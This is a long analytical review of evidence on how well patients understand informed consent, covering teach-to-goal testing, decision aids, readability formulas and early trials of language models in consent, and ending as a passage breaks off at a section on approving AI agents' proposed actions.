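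Both reviews use vote counts, so the veterans' gain of 3 points counts as a success and Eyler's gains of 10 and 11 points count as failures. The veterans' trial was large enough to detect a small effect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for a test of this kind, a trial would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. With 24 or 32 people divided equally between two groups, the chance would be about one in four. Eyler's results are therefore compatible with no effect, but trials this small would also usually miss a real 10-point gain from the questions.

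The same problem affects Nishimura's comparison with other methods. A 2007 trial by Paris and colleagues, with 99 people, counts as a success for rewritten forms because scores rose from 78% to 82%. If every intervention counts equally, the scores that Nishimura and colleagues list give an average gain of about 14 points for test/feedback, between 9 and 10 for extended discussion, and 6 for rewritten forms. Test/feedback therefore has the largest average gain, although it came last in the vote count. The averages ignore sample size and the tests varied in difficulty, so this doesn't show that testing works best, but the 33% is no evidence that it works worst. Nishimura and colleagues could not include any test/feedback trials in their pooled analysis, because the published results lacked the necessary data.

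The settings may also explain some of the difference. Glaser and colleagues reviewed consent to procedures that a doctor had recommended, mostly operations, in studies published from 2008 to 2018. Nishimura and colleagues mainly reviewed consent to research, in studies published up to September 2010. A patient about to have an operation may pay more attention than a research volunteer. Nishimura and colleagues also accepted only randomized trials, while Glaser and colleagues included three studies without random assignment, including the spine injection trial. Glaser and colleagues rated none of their 52 studies as having a low risk of bias.

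Glaser's evidence for digital tools is broader but doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Of the 13 tools, all five that included a test with feedback improved understanding, but so did six of the eight without one. Only 23 of the 43 interventions that were not interactive improved understanding, so letting people respond or find their own way through the material may help whether or not they are tested. The three conversational methods took 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes longer than ordinary consent.

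Taub's quiz is the only one of the six interventions in the table that closely resembles teach-to-goal. Its 20-point gain is encouraging, but the volunteers who retook the quiz had more practice with its questions, and practice raises scores on almost any test.

Better evidence is scarce because, as Nishimura and colleagues point out, only people who fail the first test take another, so most studies lack a proper comparison group. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of reteaching from the effects of practice and lucky guesses. A fairer trial would randomly assign people who failed the first test either to reteaching and a retest or to a retest alone.

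### Does a perfect score show understanding?

The main objection to teach-to-goal is that people may learn the answers to the test without understanding the decision. When a researcher repeats a true-or-false question, the participant can infer that their first answer was wrong and switch to the other one. Someone who had understood nothing could therefore pass on the second attempt.

Even someone who guessed afresh each time would probably pass eventually. Sudore's team repeated only the questions that a participant had missed, so a guesser could keep every lucky answer and guess again on the rest. The chance of having all seven right after *k* rounds is (1 − 1/2^*k*)^7, which is less than 1% after one round, 13% after two, 39% after three and 90% after six. Repeating all seven questions each time would cut the six-round figure to about 5%, but it would not stop anyone who remembered which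 answers were wrong and switched them.

The final pass rate of 98% in Sudore's study is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The 28% who passed the first time are more informative, because nobody had yet had a hint. Still, the participants were clearly not all guessing, since that many passed at the first attempt and 80% had passed after two rounds. They also heard the relevant parts of the form again before each retest, and many presumably learned something.

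The questionnaire that Wirshing and colleagues used is harder to pass this way. Patients had to name a serious side effect, describe two kinds of test they might have, and say how long the study would last. The researchers also repeated the whole questionnaire, so a patient who guessed right in one round had to answer correctly again in the next. Still, a patient could memorize a short phrase. For example, the correct answer to one question is that a computer chooses at random which of two drugs each patient gets. A patient might repeat this accurately and still believe that his doctor will make sure he gets the drug that suits him better.

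The researcher could reveal that mistake by asking a new question, such as "If your doctor thought the other drug would be better for you, could she choose it for you at the start?" Someone who has memorized "a computer decides" without understanding randomization may not be able to work out the answer. None of these studies retested people with new questions, so they can't show how often people who passed would have failed an unfamiliar one.

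Open questions can also reveal misunderstandings that the test writer didn't foresee. Sudore told the Institute of Medicine workshop about a patient looking at a form that tells doctors which life-sustaining treatments to give. The patient thought a box labelled "limited additional interventions" meant a few days on machines, but that option excluded intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube. A true-or-false question about whether the box meant less treatment than "full treatment" would have missed the error. In advice reproduced by MDedge, the National Quality Forum, an American healthcare standards body, likewise says that patients should show they understand and not just pass a "quiz" or repeat what they heard.

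The objection has less force when a test covers exactly what the person needs to do. Sudore cites a study of hospital patients with asthma, all of whom could use an inhaler correctly after three rounds of instruction. Teaching to that test does no harm, because patients can pass it only by using the inhaler correctly. Some facts about consent are nearly as simple. A participant who remembers that she can leave the study at any time knows something useful, even if she learned it by missing a question. Memorized answers are much less useful when a person has to weigh several facts against each other.

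### Do people still know the answers later?

A delayed test can at least show whether people remember the answers for more than a few minutes. Wirshing and colleagues repeated the same questionnaire seven days after consent, and patients scored higher than on their first attempt. But everyone had reached 100% before signing, so scores could still have fallen during the week. Patients with more disorganized thinking tended to do worse on day seven, but those with hallucinations or unusual beliefs did not.

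Glaser and colleagues provide more evidence that the gains can last beyond the conversation. Of the eight interventions with teach-back or test/feedback, five (the nurse's telephone call and four of the digital tools) improved understanding in tests given more than 24 hours later. Briefly remembering the right answers would not easily explain these results.

In Taub's trial, the volunteers who repeated the quiz scored 20 points higher at first, but Nishimura and colleagues report no significant advantage when the researchers tested retention later. They also mention another test/feedback trial that did improve retention, so the evidence is split. Fischer, McMahon and colleagues (2013), in *Participants with schizophrenia retain the information necessary for informed consent*, followed people with stable schizophrenia during drug trials and reached the conclusion in the title. Their assessment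 covered the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a trial chooses treatments to suit each patient. Testing for that belief comes closer to measuring real understanding than asking for the name of a drug.

Remembering the answers does not help patients with anything the test leaves out. Of the 52 studies that Glaser and colleagues reviewed, 44 tested whether patients understood the risks, 18 the benefits, and only 16 the alternatives. The reviewers suspect this reflects more concern with avoiding malpractice claims than with helping patients choose. If the knee patient were retaught until he got a perfect score on a test that left out the alternatives, he could list every complication of the operation without knowing that exercise or injections were an option.

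## Where does understanding stop rising?

Average scores often stop well short of full marks whatever the method, and researchers have found no single limit that explains this. Even a person who gets full marks can lack something the decision requires. Extra detail in a decision aid adds only a few points. People who know the facts may not apply them to their own case, and they are poor judges of how much they have understood. What they learn may fade, some groups may gain less than others, and many patients in ordinary clinics never open the aid. Some apparent limits come from the tests, which can't show much improvement once most people get most questions right.

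### How much does extra detail add?

The 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, by Stacey and colleagues, pooled 19 trials that compared a simple decision aid with a more detailed one. The detailed aids raised knowledge scores by 5.5 points out of 100 more than the simple ones (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 7.2). In the same edition, decision aids raised scores by 13.3 points compared with usual care. The two figures come from different trials, so they don't measure successive gains in the same people, but they suggest that the extra detail adds less knowledge than the basic aid does.

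Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Providing information about options in patient decision aids*, give almost the same figure, 5 points, from 14 trials in the previous edition. They counted an aid as more detailed if it gave information that the simple one lacked, whatever else it added. If the test covers that information, the 5-point gain may mean only that some readers learned some of the extra facts, without better understanding the material found in both aids.

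Five further trials from 2010 gave mixed results. Three found some advantage for the detailed aid, one found no difference in average knowledge, and one found that the simpler material did better. That last trial appears to be the Australian bowel screening trial for people with little schooling. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues describe its aid as containing less information than the standard material, a government booklet, but the aid included figures per 1,000 people that the booklet lacked, so the result is poor evidence that giving people less information helps them learn more.

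*Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer* (Fagerlin, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, 2021) compared two booklets on early prostate cancer among 285 American veterans. Some men got a plain booklet, written at a seventh-grade reading level, that gave risks as numbers out of 100 and included stories from other patients. The rest got a more complex one that used percentages and decision trees and also covered advanced cancer. Independent raters scored the plain booklet 66 out of 100 for quality and the complex one 31. Men who got the plain booklet found theirs more helpful, but neither group did better on the knowledge test. Its seven questions were about survival and side effects, which both booklets covered, and the pages on advanced cancer could hardly help a man with early cancer answer them.

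Readers also differ in what they want to know. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues describe men with early prostate cancer who worry about it "spreading". Some want to know how likely that is, while others want to know where it would spread, because they fear cancer in the brain more than elsewhere. A longer section on probability would not help the second group, and a test covering only probability would not show that they had missed anything.

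Extra detail can still affect decisions. In three trials in the 2014 review, fewer women chose hormone therapy for the menopause after using a detailed aid than after using a simple one (risk ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.55 to 0.98). Three trials can't show which details mattered, and the 2014 reviewers concluded that little was known about how much detail an aid needs.

### Has the benefit of decision aids levelled off?

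The average gain over usual care has hardly changed from one Cochrane edition to the next, which could suggest that decision aids have reached their limit. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* gives the earliest figure here, and the others come from the reviews themselves:

| Edition | Trials | Average gain in knowledge score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 26 | 13.8 | 11.4 to 16.2 |
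| 2014 | 42 | 13.3 | 11.2 to 15.5 |
| 2017 | 52 | 13.3 | 11.3 to 15.2 |
| 2024 | 107 | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.2 |

The intervals overlap, so the figures are compatible with either no change or a fall of a few points. The four figures are also not independent, because the editions share many of the same trials. If all 52 trials in the 2017 average stayed in the pool and every trial counted equally, the 55 newer trials must have averaged about 10.6 points to bring the overall figure down to 11.9. Newer aids may therefore have done slightly worse against their comparison groups than older ones, and the pooled figures partly hide this. In the 2024 edition, Stacey and colleagues compared the older trials with the newer ones and found effects in the same direction.

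The gain is the difference in scores between people who used an aid and people who received usual care, so it can shrink when usual care improves, even if people learn just as much from the aids. The average score with usual care was 56.9 in the 2017 edition and 55.6 in the 2024 edition, which suggests no improvement, but RNAO gives 58.6 for the 2024 data, which would suggest a small one. The gain may also differ because the newer trials deal with different decisions and use different tests.

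Stacey and colleagues also changed their rules for the 2017 edition, removing 28 trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones. The 2014 edition had pooled these comparisons separately, so removing them should have had little effect on the average gain over usual care. But since then the series has had no direct evidence on whether people learn more from detailed aids than from simple ones. When a trial had more than two groups, the 2017 reviewers used only the pair with the strongest contrast, so a simpler aid that did nearly as well would not show up in the average.

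To find a ceiling, researchers would have to keep improving an aid for one decision and test each version with the same questions until scores stopped rising. The Cochrane average combines aids for dozens of decisions, with very different results. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients* found wide variation even within cancer care. Across 15 trials, the average gain was 0.91 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), and I², the estimated share of variation between trials that is not due to chance, was 95%. Web-based aids produced a gain of 2.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for brochures.

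The meta-analysis reports confidence intervals of 1.22 to 3.64 and 0.07 to 0.87 for these two formats. These do not overlap, although the meta-analysis gives overlapping intervals as its reason for treating the difference between formats as unclear. Even so, a gain of more than two standard deviations is so large that it more likely comes from unusual tests or weak comparison groups than from websites being a better format.

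### When a test runs out of room

Scores can flatten because people have learned all they can from an explanation, or because the test has too few hard questions. In the trials behind the 2017 Cochrane average, the mean score with usual care ranged from 27.0 to 85.2 out of 100. In the trial with the highest usual-care mean, an aid could have added at most 14.8 points.

The number of patients counted as having adequate knowledge also depends on the pass mark. *Development and pilot of a decision-aid for patients with bipolar II disorder* describes a small pilot in which patients averaged 32 out of 38 on a knowledge test. Of the 31 patients, 30 had adequate knowledge with a pass mark of 50%, and 24 (77%) did with a pass mark of 75%.

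Guessing on true-or-false questions inflates scores further. If people guess at random when they don't know, a score of 90% means they knew about 80% of the answers and guessed half of the remaining 20% correctly.

Adding harder questions about the same decision would help show whether scores stopped rising because of the test or because of the people taking it. If a better explanation then raised scores again, the old test was too easy. If scores stayed low with every explanation the researchers tried, while doctors answered the same questions correctly, the cause would be the readers' own limits or how much anyone can teach them in the time available.

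### Knowing the facts and drawing the right conclusion

A trial at a children's hospital in Toronto included one question that required more than recall. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which tested 76 patients aged 10 to 18 and 99 caregivers. Participants either read a consent form or watched a video of just under seven minutes, then asked any questions they had. Both described a registry that collects medical information about people with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a form of arthritis that begins in childhood.

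Everyone then answered 12 true-or-false questions. Eleven were about facts, such as the purpose of the registry and the risk of a data breach. The other asked whether they were eligible to take part, so they had to apply the registry's rules to their own situation.

| | Video | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Eligibility question answered correctly | 35.2% | 35.6% |

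Random guessing would have got the eligibility question right about half the time. Each group scored clearly below that (the plausible range was about 25% to 46%), so most participants were probably not guessing. They seem to have shared a mistaken belief, perhaps that nobody would ask them to read about a registry they couldn't join. Only 20 of the 76 patients had the diagnosis required to join, so if every patient had assumed they were eligible and the researchers scored answers against each patient's own diagnosis, about 26% would have been right.

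Chan and colleagues offer two other explanations, that questions requiring inference may be harder and that both the form and the video may have explained eligibility badly. One question about one registry isn't enough to estimate how large the gap usually is between knowing the facts and drawing conclusions from them. But an overall score can hide such a gap, because someone who answers the 11 factual questions correctly and gets the eligibility question wrong still scores 92%.

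Decisions about treatment often depend on conclusions of this kind. The knee patient may remember that recovery takes two to three months and still not realize he should cancel next month's walking holiday. Explaining the recovery time again won't necessarily help him, because he already knows it. The surgeon would do better to ask what he has planned for the weeks after the operation.

An online survey in Romania also found that some kinds of question were much harder than others. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, asked 275 adults to read about an imaginary diagnostic procedure and answer eight multiple-choice questions. The share who answered correctly ranged from 95% on the easiest question to 65% on the hardest. People understood concrete matters, such as the purpose and risks of the procedure, better than the implications of consenting or the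 consequences of refusing.

### Do people know how much they have understood?

The Romanian participants averaged 6.8 out of 8 (85%) on the test and rated their own understanding at 4.2 out of 5. The correlation between scores and self-ratings was 0.35, where 1 would mean that people who felt they understood more always scored higher, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Squaring 0.35 gives about 0.12, so self-ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in how people ranked on the test.

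A high self-rating is reasonable for a group that got 85% right, so the averages in Tănase and colleagues' study don't show that people were overconfident, although the paper describes an "illusion of knowing". The weak correlation between self-ratings and scores does show that an individual's confidence is not a good guide to their score. Even this may be partly due to the test, because most people scored between 6 and 8, and self-ratings can't track scores closely when the scores differ so little.

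People who said they were familiar with medical terms did no better than others, nor did people willing to sign the consent form. The sample limits how far these results apply. The researchers recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and email, 71% of participants had a university education, and none faced a real procedure.

*Broad consent in the emergency department* (Fischer-Rosinský, Eienbröker and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' confidence with what they had just agreed to in four German emergency departments. The consent form lets researchers use a patient's data and samples in unspecified future studies. Patients could accept or decline each of its eight parts, such as the use of insurance data or of blood and tissue samples. Afterwards, 225 patients completed a questionnaire about which parts they had accepted.

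Of these patients, 95% said they had understood the content well. Yet on each part of the form, between 10% and 16% gave an answer that did not match what they had agreed to. So at least 16% were wrong about one or more parts, and at least 11% were wrong despite saying they had understood well.

In most of the errors, people had agreed to something but did not report it afterwards. This accounted for 33 of the 35 mismatches about future use of clinical data. Some people may have skipped a box out of haste, since a quarter of the consent conversations had been interrupted. More troubling, twelve people reported agreeing to the use of existing samples when the form showed that they had not. Consent was hypothetical at two of the hospitals, which confused some patients, so the figures may exaggerate how often people misremember a real agreement.

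How informed people feel is a better guide to the knowledge of groups than of individuals. On average, decision aids raise knowledge and make people feel better informed. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues report that detailed aids lowered the score for feeling uninformed by 3 points out of 100 compared with simple ones. But people can feel well informed whether or not they understand much. About 95% of readers felt well informed by consent forms that they had understood to very different degrees.

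### What remains months later

Most of the evidence about decision aids comes from tests soon after people used them. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* reports both short-term and long-term results. In the short term, men with an aid scored 16.3 points higher than men with usual care, although the confidence interval was very wide (3.5 to 28.9). In the long term, the difference was 5.5 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 11.5). The review rates both results as low-quality evidence.

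The long-term estimate is about a third of the short-term one, but this doesn't show that men forgot two thirds of what they learned. The two estimates may draw on different trials, and both are imprecise. The difference in knowledge between the groups would also shrink if men in the comparison groups learned more over time, perhaps from a doctor or the news, even if the other men forgot nothing.

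Forgetting matters more when people face the same decision repeatedly. A man may have to decide about prostate screening every year or two, and if he has forgotten that a test can raise a false alarm, his earlier understanding won't help him. Giving him the aid again before each decision would be more useful than expecting him to remember it.

### Who gains less?

*Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* found an average gain in knowledge of 6.5 points across five trials (confidence interval 0.8 to 12.3). This is little more than half the general Cochrane average of 11.9, but the interval includes that average, so older people may benefit just as much. In one study in the review, an aid worked better when patients' own clinician used it during the visit than when a researcher gave it to them beforehand. The 2017 Cochrane review found similar gains in knowledge for both methods,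 so the advantage seen in that one study may not apply to older people generally.

The evidence on whether education affects understanding is weak. In Romania, people with a university education scored an average of 6.9 out of 8, and those without one scored 6.8. In Toronto, Chan and colleagues found no clear difference by education among the caregivers. Their results were only about 2.4 times as likely if education made no difference as if it did, which is very little evidence either way.

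Both tests were fairly easy, which could hide an advantage for better-educated people. The Romanian survey also included hardly anyone who had left school early. Tănase and colleagues suggest that clear writing can remove educational barriers. That is plausible, but everyone in their survey read the same text, so they couldn't compare it with a less clear version.

Health literacy and numeracy (the ability to use numbers) may matter more than years of schooling. Fagerlin and colleagues list both among the possible reasons why the effects of aids vary so much, but add that researchers do not understand the variation well. The Cochrane reviewers called for more research on people with lower literacy in 2014 and 2017. But the bowel screening trial showed that a well-designed aid can help people with little schooling.

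In the German emergency departments, nurses judged that 353 of the 1,138 patients on their list could not give consent. Language was a barrier for 35% of these patients, and 22% could not grasp what the study involved. Any measure of how well people understood the form therefore leaves out many of those who would have found it hardest. Some of the excluded patients were too ill for any explanation to help, but a translated form or an interpreter could have helped others.

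People can also understand a number and reject it. Scherer and colleagues (2013), in *Belief in numbers*, studied women who received a personal estimate of their breast cancer risk from an online program. Nearly one in five did not believe the estimate, most often because they thought it did not fully account for their own or their family's medical history. Such a woman could repeat the figure and score full marks for accurate risk perception, yet base her decision on a different figure.

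She might be right. If the program had not asked about an aunt with breast cancer, her doubt would suggest that she understood how such estimates work. To tell a reasonable doubt from a misunderstanding, someone has to ask her why she disagrees and know enough about the calculation to judge her answer.

### In ordinary clinics

A decision aid raises average understanding less when many patients never look at it. In the recent American trial in ten cancer clinics, only 44% of patients looked at the aid. If an aid adds 11.9 points for each person who opens it and nothing for anyone else, the average gain at that rate is about 5 points. If clinics also send it to only half of the eligible patients, the average gain among all eligible patients falls to less than 3 points.

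Trials often include help that an ordinary clinic may not provide. Fagerlin and colleagues had research staff phone the veterans two days before their appointment to remind them to read the booklet. But the doctors worked much as usual. They knew that patients had received a booklet, but had no training in using it, and the researchers did not ask them to change their practice.

Before seeing the urologist, men with the plain booklet were more interested in sharing the decision with their doctor and more likely to consider watchful waiting, which means having no treatment unless symptoms appear. After the visit, these differences disappeared, and the two groups received similar treatments. Fagerlin and colleagues conclude that the visit appeared to change the men's preferences. Doctors did not necessarily override an informed choice, because most of the men gave their first preference before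 hearing whether they had cancer, and the biopsy result was a good reason to reconsider. But a booklet's effect before a consultation is a poor guide to its effect on the final decision.

Getting more patients to open an aid may achieve more than adding to it. With 44% opening it, a more detailed version that added 5.5 points for each reader would raise the average across all patients by about 2.4 points. Raising the share who open the existing version to 78%, the proportion who said they had read the whole booklet in the bowel screening trial, would add about 4 points. The 4-point estimate assumes the new readers would learn as much as the others, which is optimistic if some had ignored the aid because they found such material hard to read.

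## Can an AI system do the explaining and the checking?

Some patients ignore a decision aid because they find it hard to read, and others want to know something it doesn't cover. A large language model, an AI system that generates text, could rewrite the aid in simpler words and answer each patient's own questions. It could also write and mark a comprehension check. Language models can produce good consent material, but there is little evidence so far that patients who use these models understand more.

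*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 studies found in a search that ended in February 2025. In 18 of them, researchers asked a chatbot common patient questions and rated its answers, and in another ten they rated consent documents that a model had written. Only five made an AI system part of the consent process, and one of those was a simulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026), whose search ran to the end of July 2026, still describes the evidence on language models in consent as mainly from simulations and analyses of documents.

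Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so their error rates are out of date. In one study that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 invented 37% of the references it gave. In another, 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions about spinal surgery contained serious medical errors. At that rate, a patient asking ten questions would have about a 12% chance of getting at least one such answer. Newer models may do much better, but more accurate answers don't necessarily leave patients better informed. *Can ChatGPT-5 educate the public about vasectomy?*, from March 2026, tests a later model but again relies on an expert panel to judge it.

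### Trials with patients

The reviewers count three randomized trials in their text but list four in their table. Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography*, studied patients about to have an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Chung and colleagues (2024) had men use ChatGPT before a consultation about vasectomy. Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, brought ChatGPT into the surgeon's conversation with patients about to have a knee replacement.

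In the fourth trial, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) tested a knee arthritis aid that uses machine learning, but not a language model, to predict how each patient would fare after surgery. They reported a larger trial of the same aid in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (2025).

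| Trial | What the AI system did | Closest measure to understanding | Result with AI, and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin and colleagues, angiography | GPT-3 answered patients' questions | Patients' comprehension of the risks | Better with AI (p < 0.001) |
| Chung, vasectomy | GPT-4 answered questions before the consultation | The clinician's impression of how well the patient understood | 8.8 and 6.7 |
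| Gan and colleagues, 55 people | GPT-4 answered questions, and the doctor vetted the answers | Satisfaction with education before surgery, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 and 3.4 |
| Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), 129 people | Predicted each patient's results from surgery | Patients' ratings of how the decision was made, out of 100 | 68.9 and 48.8 |
| Jayakumar and colleagues (2025), 201 people | As in 2021 | As in 2021 | 84.4 and 71.4 |

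Only the angiography trial measured what patients themselves understood. The result is encouraging, especially from such an early model, but Dababneh and colleagues give only a p-value, which doesn't measure how much patients' understanding improved. They cite this trial, the vasectomy trial and the 2021 knee trial to conclude that patients who used these tools understood more, but the last two don't support that conclusion because neither reports a test of patients' knowledge.

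In the vasectomy trial, clinicians rated the patients' understanding and could probably tell who had already used ChatGPT. A man who has already put his questions to the chatbot may ask fewer in the consultation and seem well informed, whether or not he understood the answers. Doctors also tend to overestimate how much their patients know. The trial was probably tiny too, since the reported averages, spreads and p-values imply groups of only about ten men if the researchers used an ordinary t-test.

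Gan and colleagues tested a doctor using ChatGPT as a reference tool more than they tested a chatbot on its own. The doctor listened to each question and shortened it to 20 words or fewer, and an assistant typed it into a new chat. The doctor then judged the answer before explaining it to the patient. Patients in the comparison group asked only the surgeon. On admission to hospital, both groups averaged about 13.5 on an anxiety scale. After giving consent, the ChatGPT group averaged 10.5 and the comparison group 12.8.

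The paper's discussion also claims that the ChatGPT group understood knee arthritis better, but the trial included no knowledge test, only a single question about patients' education, with answers from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". Lower anxiety is a benefit, but a patient can also be calm because he hasn't taken in the risk of infection. The researchers didn't record how long the conversations took, so patients may simply have appreciated a longer talk. In their letter to the journal, *Comments on "ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty"*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that the paper doesn't report how experienced the surgeons were, although patients depended on the surgeons to judge ChatGPT's answers. They would also have liked a comparison group whose surgeons could use a search engine.

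Satisfaction with an explanation may depend more on who seems to give it than on what it says. Koliou and colleagues describe a British experiment in which people judged the same imaginary consent conversation with different speakers. More than 93% were satisfied when the speaker was a junior doctor or a surgeon, compared with 59.5% when it was an AI system, although 87.6% thought the consent obtained by the AI system was valid. This may explain why patients in the knee replacement trial were so pleased, since a doctor passed on ChatGPT's answers to them.

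In the trials of the arthritis aid, by contrast, every patient received the same educational material, and one group also rated their preferences and received a report with personal predictions. The model that made the predictions was trained on data from more than 700,000 knee replacements. Given one patient who benefited from surgery and one who didn't, it predicted a higher chance of benefit for the one who did 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

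Both groups read the same explanation, so these trials can't show whether AI explains better. They also can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the page on preferences, which needs no AI. Both trials used part of the questionnaire that Sepucha and colleagues developed for knee and hip patients, but in 2025 the researchers left out its knowledge questions, arguing that they focused on surgery and would burden patients. The first objection is reasonable, but without those questions the aid's effect on knowledge remains unknown.

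The 2025 trial also found a bigger difference in knee health than a decision aid is likely to cause. After six to nine months, patients with the full aid scored 69.5 out of 100 for knee health, compared with 47 for the others, although similar proportions had surgery. The groups may have differed in some other way.

### Easier words and weaker warnings

Language models don't always write plainly unless asked to. *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release* (Brock, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's information about a common hand operation with a standard British leaflet. ChatGPT scored 71 out of 80 on DISCERN, a checklist for the quality of treatment information, and the leaflet scored 62. But ChatGPT's text required a 12th-grade reading level (12.3), compared with a seventh-grade level (7.5) for the leaflet.

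Dababneh and colleagues swapped these figures in their table, so they count the study as one in which AI made the text easier. They report that the grade level fell in four of the five studies of consent documents. With the hand surgery figures corrected, it fell in three.

Language models can write more simply on request. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4 cut the median reading level of consent forms from 15 academic medical centers from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. But a model may make the text easier by removing something the patient needs. In a Korean study of consent documents for liver surgery, a language model shortened the sentences and improved two readability scores, but reviewers gave lower ratings to the descriptions of risk and to the documents overall. This shows that a document's readability score can improve even when reviewers think the document has become worse. It doesn't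 prove that patients would have understood the risks less well, since reviewers may value details that patients never take in.

The way readability formulas work makes this easy to miss. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the most common measure in these studies, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The sentence "Three or four people in a hundred have a serious complication within three months" has a grade level of 8.4. Changing "complication" to "problem" lowers the level to 6.7 and keeps almost all of the meaning. Replacing the whole sentence with "Serious problems are rare" lowers the level to 6.6, but the patient no longer learns how often the problems happen or over what period. A model that has to reach the sixth-grade level could make either change, and the formula would score them almost the same.

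Simplifying a text doesn't have to make it worse. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT, when asked, lowered the reading level of its answers to urology questions from grade 12.2 to grade 7.5, and the answers kept their high quality ratings. In a British study of ear, nose and throat operations, however, simplified text scored 44% higher for readability but 12% lower for quality. That study used the older GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the difference. Human writers face the same trade-off. The three-page consent form, for example, said too little about some topics.

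Some scoring systems even reward leaving numbers out. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 8x22B, an openly available model, to write the opening summaries of consent forms for four research studies. Their readability checklist gave a point for avoiding calculations, including comparisons of the probability of different risks. Sparing readers arithmetic is sensible, but people often need such comparisons to decide whether to accept a risk.

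The model's summaries scored 91% for "understandability" and the human-written ones 67%. However, the eight items behind these scores only record whether the text mentions things such as the study's purpose, risks and costs. The researchers had also used the checklist to write the model's instructions, while nothing suggests that the writers of the original forms used it. All eight raters were co-authors of the paper, and no patient read the summaries. The result shows that a model can follow a checklist, which is useful to whoever drafts the forms, but it is weak evidence that patients would understand them.

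Koliou and colleagues suggest telling the model to use only an approved leaflet, keep every number and time period, and refer questions the leaflet can't answer to the surgical team. They stress that nobody has validated their example. A simple program could check that the rewritten text keeps every number, but a person would still have to check the surrounding words, because "Only 4 in 100 have a serious problem" and "As many as 4 in 100 have a serious problem" give different impressions of the same number.

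### Questions written by a model

*AI meets informed consent*, an editorial by Waters (2025), describes a study in which Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 explain consent forms for cancer trials and write multiple-choice questions, with answers, to test whether a reader had understood. The forms came from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. In one method, GPT-4 summarized the form in a single step. In the other, it first picked out the purpose, procedures, risks, costs and benefits, then simplified them in stages. The second method produced slightly fewer errors and omissions.

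Waters reports high agreement between the model's answers and those of human annotators recruited online, but gives no figure. In more than 80% of survey responses, readers said that the summary of one trial had improved their understanding, but people often feel well informed when they are not.

High agreement is good enough for the model to write a first draft, but a clinician should approve the questions and answers before any patient sees them. If the model and the annotators agreed on 85% of questions, a ten-question check would contain one or two disputed questions on average, and only about one check in five would have none. Some of the disagreements would be the annotators' mistakes, but where the model is wrong, teach-to-goal makes the error worse, because a patient who answered correctly would have to learn the wrong answer to pass.

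A model could still make teach-to-goal harder to pass from memory by writing new questions for every round, with almost no extra work. But the most revealing questions ask patients to apply a fact to a new situation. The consent form may not state the answer, so the model would have to work it out and a clinician would have to check it.

A question writer can also test only what is in its source. If a model's summary omits non-surgical treatment, questions based on that summary will omit it too. Questions based on the full, approved document would reveal the omission.

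### Could a chatbot run teach-back?

Teach-back is harder to automate than a quiz because the patient answers in their own words. A chatbot would have to detect what the patient gets wrong and what they leave out.

A chatbot could accept a patient's wrong or vague explanation, which would falsely reassure both the patient and the surgeon, or it could "correct" one that was right. Limiting both mistakes would require an agreed source of answers, but even human experts differ on whether two months is a correct answer for recovery from a knee replacement. Koliou and colleagues point out that the same model may also respond differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. Two patients who understood equally well could therefore get different verdicts.

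Still, a program might be more consistent than busy staff, who may skip teach-back even when they believe they use it, because it can prompt every patient who opens it. Patients might also be less embarrassed to give a machine a wrong answer, although those who struggle with reading or typing would probably find it harder to use.

Koliou and colleagues accept that conversational tools can prompt teach-back and flag unanswered questions, but warn that completing teach-back doesn't establish that a patient is capable of deciding or is choosing freely. A man might explain a knee replacement perfectly but have agreed to it only because his family insisted. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025), a review that included eight studies of AI, concluded that AI was not yet suitable for use without medical oversight.

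Dababneh and colleagues favor a "warm handoff", in which a clinician goes through the AI-generated material with the patient. For teach-back, the chatbot could give the surgeon the patient's own words and the points it had corrected, so she would know where to start and could recheck those points.

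## Do such tools help people judge what an AI agent proposes to do?

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, files or payments. Many agents pause before a consequential step and ask the user for permission. The user must then judge an action the agent proposes to take on their behalf, whereas a patient who explains a knee replacement to a chatbot is deciding about his own knee. People judge these requests better when they can see more of what the agent has already done, but the best evidence is one small study. Even with the best prompt in that study, people approved about a quarter of the proposals that broke the user's instructions.

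### Four ways to ask for approval

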